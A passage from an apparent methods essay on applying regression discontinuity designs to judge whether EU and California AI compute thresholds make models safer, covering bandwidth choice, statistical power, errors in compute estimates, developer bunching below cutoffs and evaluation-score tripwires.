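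The bandwidth is how far from the cutoff a model can be and still be included. A bandwidth of 1 on this scale includes models from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. It shouldn't be wider here, because California's duties begin above 10²⁶ FLOP and their effects would be mixed with those of the EU's duties.

The researcher then fits a straight line to the models on each side by ordinary least squares:

below the cutoff: harmful answers = 29.4 + 9.0x

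above the cutoff: harmful answers = 23.1 + 11.5x

At the cutoff, x is zero, so the estimated effect is 23.1 − 29.4 = −6.3 percentage points. The standard error is about 1.6, and the conventional 95 per cent interval runs from −10.1 to −2.5.

With a bandwidth of 0.6, or about a factor of four in compute on either side of the cutoff, only six models remain. The estimate hardly changes, at −5.3, but the interval runs from −18.8 to 8.1. But a wide window assumes the relationship is linear over a long range. If it curves, the fitted lines will miss the true values at the cutoff. When models are evenly spread, halving the bandwidth cuts this bias to about a quarter but doubles the variance.

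Standard software picks the bandwidth that minimises the expected squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. The best bandwidth is proportional to the number of models to the power −1/5, so it halves only when there are 32 times as many models. Most software also gives more weight to models near the cutoff. With the usual triangular weights and a bandwidth of 1, a model at 2 × 10²⁵ gets a weight of 0.70 and one at 8 × 10²⁵ gets 0.10.

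Calonico, Cattaneo and Titiunik (2014), in *Robust Nonparametric Confidence Intervals for Regression-Discontinuity Designs*, found a problem with the intervals that researchers had been reporting. The bandwidth that minimises squared error deliberately accepts some bias, but the conventional interval assumes there is none. It therefore misses the true effect more often than the advertised 5 per cent of the time. Their solution is to estimate the bias from a more flexible curve, usually a quadratic, and subtract it. They also enlarge the standard error, because the bias estimate is itself uncertain:

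robust interval = (estimated jump − estimated bias) ± 1.96 × robust standard error

Suppose the estimated jump is −6.3, the bias estimated from the quadratic is −0.8, and the standard error rises from 1.6 to 1.9. The interval is then −5.5 ± 3.7, or −9.2 to −1.8. This is now the standard interval to report, so it is worth looking for when judging an RD study. It helps little with a dataset of ten models, because curvature is hard to estimate from five points on each side.

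### Looking for other jumps

If the comparison is fair, characteristics that the rule could not have affected should not change abruptly at the cutoff. Researchers can check this by running the same analysis with each of these characteristics (covariates) in place of the outcome. For example, an estimated jump of 40 percentage points in the share of models from Chinese developers would suggest that models on either side of the cutoff differ in more than their legal duties.

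Candidates are easy to find. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, publishes the largest public database of AI models. DataHub's *All AI Models*, a copy of this database with about 21,000 entries, includes fields for the developer's country, the type of organisation, the release date, the training hardware and whether the weights are public.

Some of these characteristics make better tests than others. A company's home country is fixed long before it trains a model. Its decision to release the weights, however, may be a response to the rule, since open-source models lose their exemption from some EU duties at 10²⁵ FLOP. A jump in openness could therefore be an effect of the threshold rather than a sign of a bad comparison. The researcher should report it but shouldn't adjust for it as if it were a fixed characteristic.

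It also helps to look for jumps in the outcome where there shouldn't be any. An estimate at 2 × 10²⁵, using only models above the real cutoff, should be close to zero. So should an estimate at 10²⁵ for models released before the EU's duties existed. If either test shows a drop in harmful answers as large as the one in the main estimate, the lines are probably fitting noise or curvature.

### When only a few models are close

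Fitting lines uses models far from the cutoff to learn about models at the cutoff. *Randomization Inference in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (Cattaneo, Frandsen and Titiunik, 2015) developed an alternative called local randomization and applied it to close US Senate elections. The researcher chooses a window around the cutoff so narrow that which side a case fell on was plausibly a matter of luck, then analyses the cases inside it as a small randomised experiment.

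To choose the window, the researcher starts with the few cases nearest the cutoff and widens it step by step, checking at each step that the covariates on the two sides are still similar. The window stops growing when they begin to differ. Suppose this leaves eight models between 8 × 10²⁴ and 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with these rates of harmful answers:

- below the cutoff: 27, 29, 30 and 32 per cent
- above the cutoff: 21, 23, 24 and 28 per cent

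The averages are 29.5 and 24, a difference of −5.5 points. To see whether chance could easily produce this difference, the researcher assumes the treatment had no effect on any model. The eight rates would then have been the same whichever four models were treated. Of the 70 ways to choose four models out of eight, four give a difference of at least 5.5 points in either direction, so the p-value is 4/70, or about 0.057.

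This calculation is exact even with very few cases, whereas the formulas behind the robust interval are approximations that improve with sample size. But with three models on each side there are only 20 possible arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Even a perfect safeguard's effect would therefore not be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

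Local randomization in this simple form also assumes that, within the window, compute is related to the outcome only through the treatment. This is a stronger assumption than continuity. If harmful answers rise by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the window above creates a bias of about 1 point. Widening it to a factor of two in each direction raises the bias to 3 points, half the size of a true effect of −6. The researcher can adjust for the slope, but the estimate then depends on a fitted line again.

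### How many models there are

Kumar and Manning reported about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10²⁶. They forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶.

To see how many are close to a cutoff, a researcher can use a list from Epoch AI, which gives estimates for individual models up to about the middle of 2025. It contains 33 models, which fall into these bands:

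| Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Models |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ | 9 |
| Above 2 and up to 5 × 10²⁵ | 12 |
| Above 5 × 10²⁵ and up to 10²⁶ | 2 |
| Above 10²⁶ | 2 |
| Probably above 10²⁵, no figure | 8 |

The nine models closest to the EU's compute threshold come from eight developers, including Mistral, Nvidia, Huawei and the oil company Aramco. This spread makes the observations more independent, but all nine models were released before the EU's duties began in August 2025, so they can't be used to estimate the rule's effect. They can still be used in a placebo test and to show how many models can cluster near the threshold.

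Epoch puts Llama 3 70B, Yi-Lightning and Meta's video model Movie Gen just under 10²⁵ FLOP. It lists another 22 models that it believes are below the threshold, but it can't confidently rule out that they are above it. Some of these are probably the untreated cases that would be most useful to a study, if anyone can establish how much compute they used.

Even fewer models were near California's threshold of 10²⁶. Within a factor of two of it, Epoch's list has four models below and only Claude Opus 4 above, and the compute estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. The number has probably grown a good deal since. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Epoch puts the largest known training run, for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, so all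 the known models above California's threshold are fairly close to it.

These counts treat models that share a training run as one. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A law might treat the two separately, and a researcher could double the sample by doing the same, but the second model would add much less information than an unrelated one.

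A more awkward problem with using Epoch's list as a dataset is that Epoch searched specifically for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, reviewing leading developers' releases, leaderboards and popular downloads. Below that threshold, a model is more likely to be in the database if it was influential or widely used. Epoch found at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 met its criteria for notability. If the search method changes at the legal threshold, the mix of models in the data may also change abruptly there. A study should apply one search procedure to the whole window, say from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

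### What 60 models could detect

Suppose the search finds 60 suitable models, 30 on each side of the cutoff. Measure the outcome in units of its standard deviation, meaning how much models with similar compute typically differ from one another. In a randomised trial with these 60 models, the standard error of the estimated effect would be

√(1/30 + 1/30) = 0.26

In an RD study whose models are evenly spread across the window, it would be twice as large, at 0.52. The reason is that the researcher needs the height of each line at the cutoff, which is the very end of the data on that side. A small error in the slope barely matters in the middle of a line, but at the end it moves the prediction a lot. For a line fitted to n models, the variance of the prediction at the cutoff is

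(σ² / n) × [1 + (distance from the average x to the cutoff)² / variance of x]

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome around the line. If the models are evenly spread over a width h, the average is h/2 from the cutoff and the variance of x is h²/12. The fraction is then (h²/4) / (h²/12) = 3, and the whole bracket is 4. An RD study with 60 models is therefore about as informative as a randomised trial with 15.

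A study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the 5 per cent level if the effect is about 2.8 standard errors. That is 0.7 standard deviations for the trial and 1.4 for the RD study. If similar models typically differ by 8 percentage points in their rate of harmful answers, the RD study could reliably detect a drop from 20 per cent to 8 per cent. A safeguard that lowered the rate from 20 per cent to 12 per cent would be very valuable, but the study would have only about an even chance of detecting its effect.

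| True effect (standard deviations) | Models needed, randomised trial | Models needed, RD |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 16 | 64 |
| 1.0 | 32 | 126 |
| 0.5 | 126 | 502 |
| 0.2 | 785 | 3,140 |

Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, which is not small, would take about 250 models on each side of the threshold. Kumar and Manning's highest forecast for 2028 is 306 models above 10²⁵, which would be just about enough for the upper side if most of those models were within the window and subject to the rule.

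With only 60 models, a statistically significant estimate would also be misleadingly large. An estimate has to exceed about 1.0 standard deviations to be significant, so if the true effect is 0.5, every significant estimate in the right direction is at least about double that. Readers should therefore discount a large first estimate from a small study of an AI threshold, especially if several such studies were run and only that one was published.

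Covariate tests have the same weakness, so passing all of them is only weak evidence that models just above and below the threshold are comparable. For example, if half of all models have public weights, the standard deviation of that covariate is 0.5, and a test with 60 models would reliably detect only a jump of about 72 percentage points or more.

This assumes 60 independent models, which is optimistic. Suppose 12 developers each have five models, and models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5 in the part of the outcome that compute does not explain. If each developer's models are also close together in compute, the variance of the estimate increases by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, so the 60 models provide as much information as 20 independent ones. The standard error rises to 0.89 and the smallest reliably detectable effect to 2.5 standard deviations. Developers with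 models on both sides of the threshold help, because the researcher can compare models that share staff and methods, although they may also share safeguards.

Better measurement can recover some of the loss. With 60 independent models, the smallest detectable effect falls from 1.4 standard deviations to 1.0 if other information, such as how well each developer's previous model resisted misuse, explains half of the remaining variation. This is probably the cheapest improvement available, and it doesn't require training another model.

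### Errors in the compute figures

So far we have assumed that the researcher knows each model's compute exactly. In practice many developers keep it secret, and there is no standard way to calculate it, as Heim and Koessler point out. They would count only the main training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to that run's compute, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of. But under the AI Act's recitals, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data count too. A model that used 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in its main run would cross the EU's threshold if fine-tuning added another 14 per cent. Reinforcement learning has since become a much bigger part of training, so the choice of definition now matters more.

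When a developer publishes the size of a model and its training data, outsiders can estimate its training compute reasonably well. A common approximation multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (the word fragments a model learns from), and then by six. For Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as Epoch's figure. For developers that don't publish these figures, Epoch has to use weaker clues, such as benchmark scores, spending and access to chips. It estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP based on a remark about cost, but with a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶, which covers almost the whole gap between the European and American cutoffs.

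Even modest errors in compute estimates put many models on the wrong side of the cutoff. Suppose the errors are normally distributed around zero on the log₁₀ scale, with a standard deviation of 0.30, which corresponds to a factor of two. A model at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP is 0.097 below the 10²⁵ cutoff on that scale, or 0.32 standard deviations, so there is about a 37 per cent chance that its estimate falls above the cutoff.

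A factor of two is about as good as the public data get. Epoch AI labels its estimates "Confident" if they are accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" within 10 and "Speculative" within 30. Epoch AI's *Changelog* explains that the labels refer to 90 per cent intervals. If the errors are normal on the log scale, the labels imply the following:

| Label | One standard deviation | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP lands above the line | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP lands above the line |
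|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 2 | 15% | 37% |
| Likely | Factor of 4 | 31% | 44% |
| Speculative | Factor of 8 | 37% | 46% |

When a model's compute estimate is speculative, deciding which side of a nearby threshold it belongs on is close to guessing at random. Local randomization is unusable in that case, because it depends entirely on the models nearest the threshold.

Errors in estimated compute also bias line-fitting. Which duties apply to a model depends on its true compute, but the researcher sorts models by estimated compute. Some models just below the apparent cutoff are therefore treated and some just above it are not, so the share of treated models rises gradually instead of jumping. If models are evenly spread, the window extends tenfold each way and one standard deviation of the error is a factor of two, the fitted lines recover only about 31 per cent of the true effect.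 A real drop of 6 points in harmful answers would look like a drop of 1.9. Researchers usually narrow the window to reduce bias, but here that would shrink the estimate further.

If the researcher knows which models are legally treated, for instance from the Commission's list of systemic-risk models, fuzzy RD can correct the estimate, because the jump in the share of treated models has also shrunk to about 31 per cent of its true size. But the correction increases the standard error in the same proportion, from 0.52 to about 1.7. With 60 models, only effects above 4.5 standard deviations would be reliably detectable, and few safeguards could have an effect that large. Leaving out every model whose range includes the cutoff is no better, because even if all the estimates were in the "Confident" class, it would remove every model from about 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵, including the nine nearest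 the cutoff on Epoch's list.

Worse, the errors are related to capability. When Epoch AI tested its benchmark method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Qwen2.5 72B, which used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at 1.5 × 10²⁵ and a Llama 3 model that used 6.3 × 10²⁴ at 2.0 × 10²⁵, wrongly placing both above the EU's threshold. For Inflection-2.5, the developer's statement implied 8.4 × 10²⁴, but Epoch entered 1.0 × 10²⁵ because the model outperformed its predecessor, which had used that much.

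Estimating compute from benchmark scores is sensible for a general database like Epoch's, but it is a serious problem for a regression discontinuity study. If a model performs unusually well for its compute, the estimate will be too high and may wrongly place the model above the threshold. Unusually capable models may also be unusually dangerous, so the models that appear to be covered by the rule could show extra harm that has nothing to do with it. Researchers should avoid benchmark-based estimates near the threshold, even if this leaves a smaller sample.

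### Anthropic's disclosure

Outsiders can rarely check their compute estimates, but in December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Kaplan attributes much of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that many of the models used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

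The disclosure changed at least one careful outside estimate. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov revisited an earlier guess that Anthropic had initially trained its Opus 4 series with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov now thinks the figure may be about a quarter of that, which would move those models from well above California's threshold to just below it. Part of the revision concerns number formats. Chips perform at least twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so anyone who infers compute from chip time has to guess which format the developer used.

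Compute estimates that are all too high or all too low shift the apparent threshold, rather than just blurring it as random errors do. If every estimate were double the true value, models estimated at 10²⁶ would really be at 5 × 10²⁵, where none of California's duties begin. A researcher could then find no jump at an estimated 10²⁶ even if the law worked perfectly. A larger sample would not help, especially if one wrong assumption about a developer affects all of its models.

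The disclosure partly helps a study of the California law, because it suggests that there are more highly capable models below 10²⁶ than public lists implied. But they aren't all clean comparison cases. Kaplan wrote "most", and Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models could still be above the threshold. One model above it triggers the developer-wide duties, so a smaller Claude model may benefit from them too. Only the duties that attach to each model, such as the report before release, would clearly differ between models above and below the threshold.

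"Less than 10²⁶" also shows which side of the threshold a model is on but not how far it is from it, and fitting the lines requires both. Regulators are better placed than outside estimators to supply the exact figures. Providers already have to give the Commission evidence when they cross the EU's threshold, so the Commission could let researchers analyse those figures in confidence. It would still need figures for models just below the threshold, whose providers have no duty to notify it.

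## Checking whether developers position themselves around the cutoff

An RD study can fail even when every compute figure is correct. If developers choose which side of the cutoff to be on, those just below it may differ from those just above in caution, budget or legal exposure. The jump in the outcome will then reflect these differences as well as the safety measure.

McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, compares this to a drug trial. A doctor randomly assigns heart patients to two waiting rooms, planning to give a statin to everyone in room A and a placebo to everyone in room B. Some patients in room B hear of the plan and move to room A. The two groups are no longer comparable, but the doctor could notice that room A is unusually full.

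Suppose twelve AI models are within a factor of 1.6 of 10²⁵ FLOP, and six would fall on each side of that threshold if no developer tried to avoid the rule. On each side, three models come from careful developers and give harmful answers to 26 per cent of dangerous requests, while three come from careless developers and do so for 34 per cent. The safeguard required above the threshold lowers either rate by 6 percentage points. Now suppose one type of developer avoids the rule, so its three models that would have landed just above the threshold land just below it instead.

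| Who avoids the rule | Models below / above | Harmful answers just below (%) | Harmful answers just above (%) | Apparent effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 / 6 | 30.0 | 24.0 | −6.0 |
| Careless developers | 9 / 3 | 31.3 | 20.0 | −11.3 |
| Careful developers | 9 / 3 | 28.7 | 28.0 | −0.7 |

Careless developers might stay below the cutoff to escape scrutiny, while careful ones might do so because they can't afford the compliance work or their lawyers are cautious. The safeguard looks almost twice as good as it is if the careless developers stay below, and nearly useless if the careful ones do. The number of models on each side is the same in both cases, so counting models can show that developers are avoiding the cutoff but not which way this biases the result.

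### How exactly developers control compute

McCrary distinguishes partial from complete manipulation. The students who sat the hard exam had only partial control of their scores, which usually doesn't invalidate the design. The economist David Lee showed that the design is valid as long as each type of person near the cutoff is as likely to land just above it as just below.

Complete manipulation usually ruins the design. McCrary's example is the US law against job discrimination, which covers firms with 15 or more employees. An employer who wants to discriminate and would otherwise hire 15, 16 or 17 people can stop at 14.

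Developers can plan training compute in advance, which makes it much more like headcount than like an exam score. Most of the remaining uncertainty is legal. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute rules are easy to exploit because they leave so many details of measurement open. The same vagueness might lead a cautious developer to aim for 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even with that safety margin, the developer's position below the threshold would be chosen, not random.

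### A test for crowding below the line

McCrary's density test looks for the crowded waiting room. The researcher sorts the cases into narrow bands, none of which straddles the cutoff, and counts them. A line fitted to the counts on each side, with more weight on the nearest bands, gives two heights at the cutoff. The test statistic is

θ = ln(height just above) − ln(height just below)

If nobody has sorted, θ should be close to zero. McCrary tried the test on elections to the US House of Representatives from 1900 to 1990 and found no jump at the winning line. Thousands of voters can't easily coordinate to produce a narrow win. But he found strong evidence of manipulation in votes on bills inside the House, where members trade votes and know how their colleagues will vote.

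The invented histogram below extends the earlier example to 60 models, in ten bands of equal width on the logarithmic scale.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Models, no avoidance | Models, with avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ to 6.3 × 10²⁴ (four bands) | 6 in each | 6 in each |
| 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | 6 | 9 |
| 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 6 | 3 |
| 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ (four bands) | 6 in each | 6 in each |

With avoidance and a bandwidth of 1, the fitted heights at the cutoff are 8.7 models per band below and 3.3 above, so θ = ln(3.3 / 8.7) = −0.97. McCrary's formula for the standard error is

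√[4.8 × (1/density above + 1/density below) / (number of models × bandwidth)]

Density here means the share of all models per unit of log₁₀ compute. It is 8.7 / (60 × 0.2) = 0.725 below the cutoff and 0.275 above it, which gives the estimate a standard error of 0.63. The estimate is 1.5 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.13), so the test does not detect the avoidance, even though half of the developers that would have landed just above the cutoff stayed below it.

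The test would need about 200 models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting avoidance on this scale. McCrary's smallest simulation used 1,000 observations. A simpler check treats the 12 models nearest the line as coin tosses. Chance alone would split them at least as unevenly as 9 to 3 in 15 per cent of cases, so this check is inconclusive too. *rddensity* (Cattaneo and Jansson, 2024) offers free software for a newer version of the test that selects the bandwidth from the data, but no software can make up for so few models. A report of "no evidence of manipulation" from a few dozen models is therefore very weak evidence that developers aren't avoiding an AI threshold.

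The test can also detect only a net movement in one direction, a limit that more data wouldn't fix. McCrary imagines teachers who mark an exam that decides who goes to summer school. They fail some students who would benefit and pass an equal number who would not. This badly biases the comparison between the two groups but leaves the number of students in each unchanged. The test could likewise miss manipulation if some AI developers shrank their training runs to avoid the EU's duties while a similar number enlarged theirs for the prestige of a "systemic risk" model.

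### French firms at 49 employees

The best-known example of crowding below a legal threshold comes from France, where firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and meet several other obligations. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found a spike in the number of manufacturing firms with 49 employees and a shortage of firms with 50 to about 59. About 12 per cent of firms with 49 employees stayed at that size for a second year, compared with 4 per cent of firms with 47.

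The firms just below the threshold were also unusually productive for their size, apparently because some of them would otherwise have grown past it. Garicano and colleagues therefore warn in a footnote that a simple RD study of productivity at 50 employees would be misleading. They estimate that the rules cost larger firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

These results rest mostly on the headcounts that firms put on their tax returns. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) recalculated headcounts from payroll records, using the same definition, and the spike disappeared. The share of firms that understated their size rose from about 50 to 70 per cent at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to understate by one, firms with 51 by two, and so on, which put their reported headcount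 at 49.

Garicano and colleagues had doubted this possibility. They pointed to heavy fines, to some 2,190 inspectors, and to changes in investment and working hours near the threshold that firms would have no reason to fake. Askenazy and colleagues reply that a wrong headcount on a tax return carries no tax penalty and that inspectors give it little attention. Honest error can't easily explain why firms understated their headcount by just enough, so much of the spike probably came from deliberate underreporting.

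The obligations also followed declared headcount. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25 to 60 per cent as declared headcount passed 49, but hardly changed when recalculated headcount passed 50. An RD study that uses declared headcount therefore compares honest firms with firms that understate their size, while one that uses recalculated headcount has almost no jump in treatment from which to estimate an effect.

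AI developers could also train with less compute or merely report less. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that secret evasion is very unlikely, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That seems right for an outright lie, but a developer would risk much less by interpreting an unclear counting rule in its own favor. To tell whether a developer used less compute or only reported less, a researcher would need to compare declared compute with an independent measure, such as a cloud provider's record of chip use.

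Compute estimates based on public information are too rough to show whether developers position themselves around the cutoff. In Garicano and colleagues' model of the French data, random errors with a standard deviation of about a factor of 1.6 would make the effect of the rules almost impossible to see. Even Epoch AI's "Confident" compute estimates have larger errors, with a standard deviation of about a factor of two.

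### US companies near the $75 million line

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires outside auditors to vouch for a company's internal financial controls. Regulators exempted companies whose public float (the market value of the shares that insiders don't hold) was below $75 million. Companies have less control over their float than over their headcount because share prices move unpredictably. They can still influence it, for example by having insiders buy shares or by timing the release of bad news.

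Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, measured how many did. The paper fits a smooth curve to the number of companies at each level of float, leaving out the region around the cutoff, and compares the curve's prediction for that region with the actual count. From 2003 to 2015 there were 151 more observations between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,121 the curve predicted, an excess of 13 per cent. There was no detectable excess before the law.

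The excess came almost entirely from the years up to 2009 and virtually disappeared afterwards, even though Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010. A researcher should therefore test for sorting in the years the study covers rather than rely on a result from another period.

Peter Iliev had already used this threshold in a 2010 RD study of 301 firms. According to Dharmapala, Iliev noticed some bunching in the 2004 figures and dealt with it by using each company's 2002 float as an instrument for its 2004 float. Companies could not have adjusted their 2002 figures to a Sarbanes-Oxley threshold that did not yet exist. A company at $80 million in 2002 was more likely than one at $70 million to be covered in 2004, for reasons unrelated to avoidance. Iliev concluded that complying with the law reduced the market value of small firms.

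### What a researcher can do about sorting

Iliev's solution is the most convincing, but it is hard to copy for AI. A company has a float every year, but a new model has no compute figure from earlier years. The nearest substitute is the compute of the developer's previous models. To rule out positioning, those models would have to predate the cutoffs, and both the EU's figure and the 10²⁶ that California took from the US executive order have been public since 2023. With training compute growing about fourfold a year, a developer's largest run would have grown 64-fold in the three years to 2026, so its size in 2023 is a poor guide to which side of a cutoff the developer's next model would naturally fall on.

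A better opportunity would arise if the Commission changed the EU's threshold without much warning. Developers can't change the compute of models they have already trained, so a researcher could compare those models on either side of the new threshold.

A simpler remedy, called a "donut" RD, is to drop the cases nearest the cutoff, where the sorting is likely to be worst, and extend the fitted lines across the gap. In the 60-model example, dropping the 12 models within a factor of 1.6 of the cutoff raises the standard error from 0.52 to 0.80 standard deviations of the outcome, and the smallest effect the study could reliably detect from 1.4 to about 2.2. The excluded range must also be wide enough to include the amount of compute developers would have used without the cutoff. If a developer that would have trained at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP goes down to 9 × 10²⁴, dropping only the nearest models removes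 the model it trained but leaves the data still missing one at 3 × 10²⁵.

Alternatively, the researcher can accept the sorting and work out how much it could have biased the estimate. *Bounds on Treatment Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Gerard, Rokkanen and Rothe, 2020) shows that the data then give a range for the effect instead of a single estimate.

When careless developers avoid the rule, there are nine models below the line and three above. If the three above belong to developers who ignore the threshold, and such developers are equally likely to land on either side, then about three of the nine below are also theirs, but the researcher doesn't know which. The models above the line give harmful answers at a rate of 20 per cent. If the three below are those with the lowest rates, at 26 per cent, the effect is 20 − 26 = −6 points. If they are three of those at 34 per cent,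 it is −14. The true effect is −6, at one end of this range.

The range gets wider as manipulation increases, and with so few models, sampling adds further uncertainty. The range also applies only to developers who don't respond to the threshold. Still, when Gerard and colleagues applied their bounds to unemployment insurance in Brazil, the range remained informative even though manipulation had a sizable effect on the estimates.

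### What bunching reveals about cost

Bunching is bad for an RD study, but it also gives a rough idea of what developers would pay to avoid the duties. The estimate comes from the developer that is indifferent between staying at the cutoff and going above it, because for that developer the cost of the duties equals the profit it would give up by training a smaller model.

Suppose that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs $15 million, that cost is proportional to compute, and that models are missing between 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁵. The developer that is indifferent between stopping at the cutoff and accepting the duties would then have trained at 1.5 × 10²⁵, for $22.5 million. Suppose also that each doubling of compute adds the same amount of revenue. If 1.5 × 10²⁵ was the most profitable size, cutting the run back to 10²⁵ loses 22.5 × ln(1.5) = $9.1 million in revenue and saves $7.5 million in compute. The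 difference, $1.6 million, is roughly what the developer thinks the duties would cost. Developers that had planned smaller runs would lose less by cutting back, so they stay below the cutoff, while those that had planned larger runs accept the duties.

Garicano and colleagues made a similar comparison for France. Using their model, they estimated that the rules cost a firm with about 59 employees €13,863 a year. Based on company accounts, growing from 49 to 59 employees appeared to add about €13,521 in profit. The two figures are close, as the model implies they should be for a firm that is indifferent between the two sizes.

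The $1.6 million estimate depends on how much it costs developers to stay below the threshold. Dharmapala points out that an absence of bunching could mean either that compliance is cheap or that avoidance is expensive. Developers can also raise a model's capability without raising its counted compute, so staying below may cost them less than this calculation assumes. In that case, the duties would cost less than $1.6 million. The estimate covers only what the duties cost developers and does not measure whether they make models safer.

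### Avoidance or cheaper training?

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but a large number of models below that threshold isn't enough to show that developers are avoiding California's rules. Hooker documented in 2024 that better data and training methods were letting small models overtake much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with only 4.5 per cent as many parameters. If the same capability needs less compute every year, many good models will fall below 10²⁶ FLOP even if no law used that threshold.

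The cost calculation also suggests that avoidance could explain only a narrow gap. At the same price per operation, a run at the cutoff of 10²⁶ operations costs $150 million. If the duties cost a developer $1.6 million, cutting a run back to the cutoff pays only if the planned size was at most about 1.15 × 10²⁶. A developer avoiding the rules would have no reason to go far below the cutoff, yet many of Anthropic's models are well below it. Cheaper training therefore seems the more likely explanation for most of these models. A few developers close to the cutoff may still be avoiding the rules, especially small ones, for whom the duties are a bigger burden.

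With exact compute figures, a researcher could look for several differences:

- Avoidance should leave a pile of models just below 10²⁶ and a gap just above it, with nothing similar at 5 × 10²⁵ or 2 × 10²⁶. Cheaper training should shift the whole distribution down.
- Avoidance should vary with the law. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and California passed SB 53 that September, so a pile caused by these rules should have shrunk among runs planned in between, unless developers expected a new law.
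- Developers with more to lose should bunch more. A company that already has one model above the line has most of the developer-wide duties anyway, so it gains little by keeping the next model below.

A gap just above the cutoff could also appear because models are missing from public lists. Kumar and Manning note that rules of this kind may make it less attractive to release the models they cover. A developer might train a model above the cutoff and then use it only internally or release it elsewhere. Researchers would need to count unreleased models too.

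The most useful evidence would be each developer's dated training plans. A developer that planned a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cut it to 9.5 × 10²⁵ after its lawyers read the bill is avoiding the threshold. If its engineers had instead found a way to reach the same performance with less compute, the plans should also record that, along with the experiments behind it. Outsiders rarely see such documents, but a regulator could ask for them.

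## Using evaluation results as the trigger

A developer can plan the size of a training run closely, but not the finished model's score on a difficult test. The evaluation results that developers have said will trigger stronger safeguards, called tripwires, therefore look like better running variables than training compute.

Suppose a developer promises to add a safeguard to every model that solves at least half of 400 tasks related to biological weapons. A model with a true success rate of 49 per cent gets a score with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so it has about a 34 per cent chance of reaching 50 per cent and getting the safeguard. A model with a true rate of 51 per cent has the same chance of missing it. Chance plays a large part in which of these two models gets the safeguard, so comparing them is fair. Errors in the score don't undermine the comparison as long as the developer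 acts on the score it recorded. Errors in compute figures were a problem because the researcher sorted models by one figure, while the law's requirements depended on a different one.

The developer must record a score for every model, including those that fall well short of the cutoff, or the safeguarded models will have no comparison group. It must fix the cutoff before it sees the scores, because otherwise it can choose one that fits decisions it has already made. It must also use the score to decide which models get the safeguard. Occasional overrides only make the design fuzzy, but if executives weigh the score against other information every time, the probability of getting the safeguard may not jump at any score.

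Company policies rarely meet these conditions. Anthropic's current policy doesn't specify in advance which evaluations will serve as triggers. A checkpoint in its older *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) came closer. It applied to models that could carry out "a wide range" of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. By the time a model reached it, Anthropic would aim to be close to its ASL-3 security standard, publish an update and begin fuller testing. Task length is easy to record, but the policy didn't say what share of the tasks a model had to complete.

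Anthropic also has evaluation scores, but its policy sets no cutoffs for them. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent on Anthropic's test of whether models could substitute for its researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent. If Anthropic had announced beforehand that a score of 60 per cent would trigger better security, Model 2 would have been just above the cutoff and Mythos Preview not far below it.

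Developers can also move the cutoffs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. Mowshowitz expects developers to modify a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a model as having crossed if it seems dangerous but technically hasn't. This may be good for safety, but the models that got safeguards would then be the ones that looked most dangerous, which is the confounding an RD study is supposed to remove.

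### ASL-3 safeguards without a crossing

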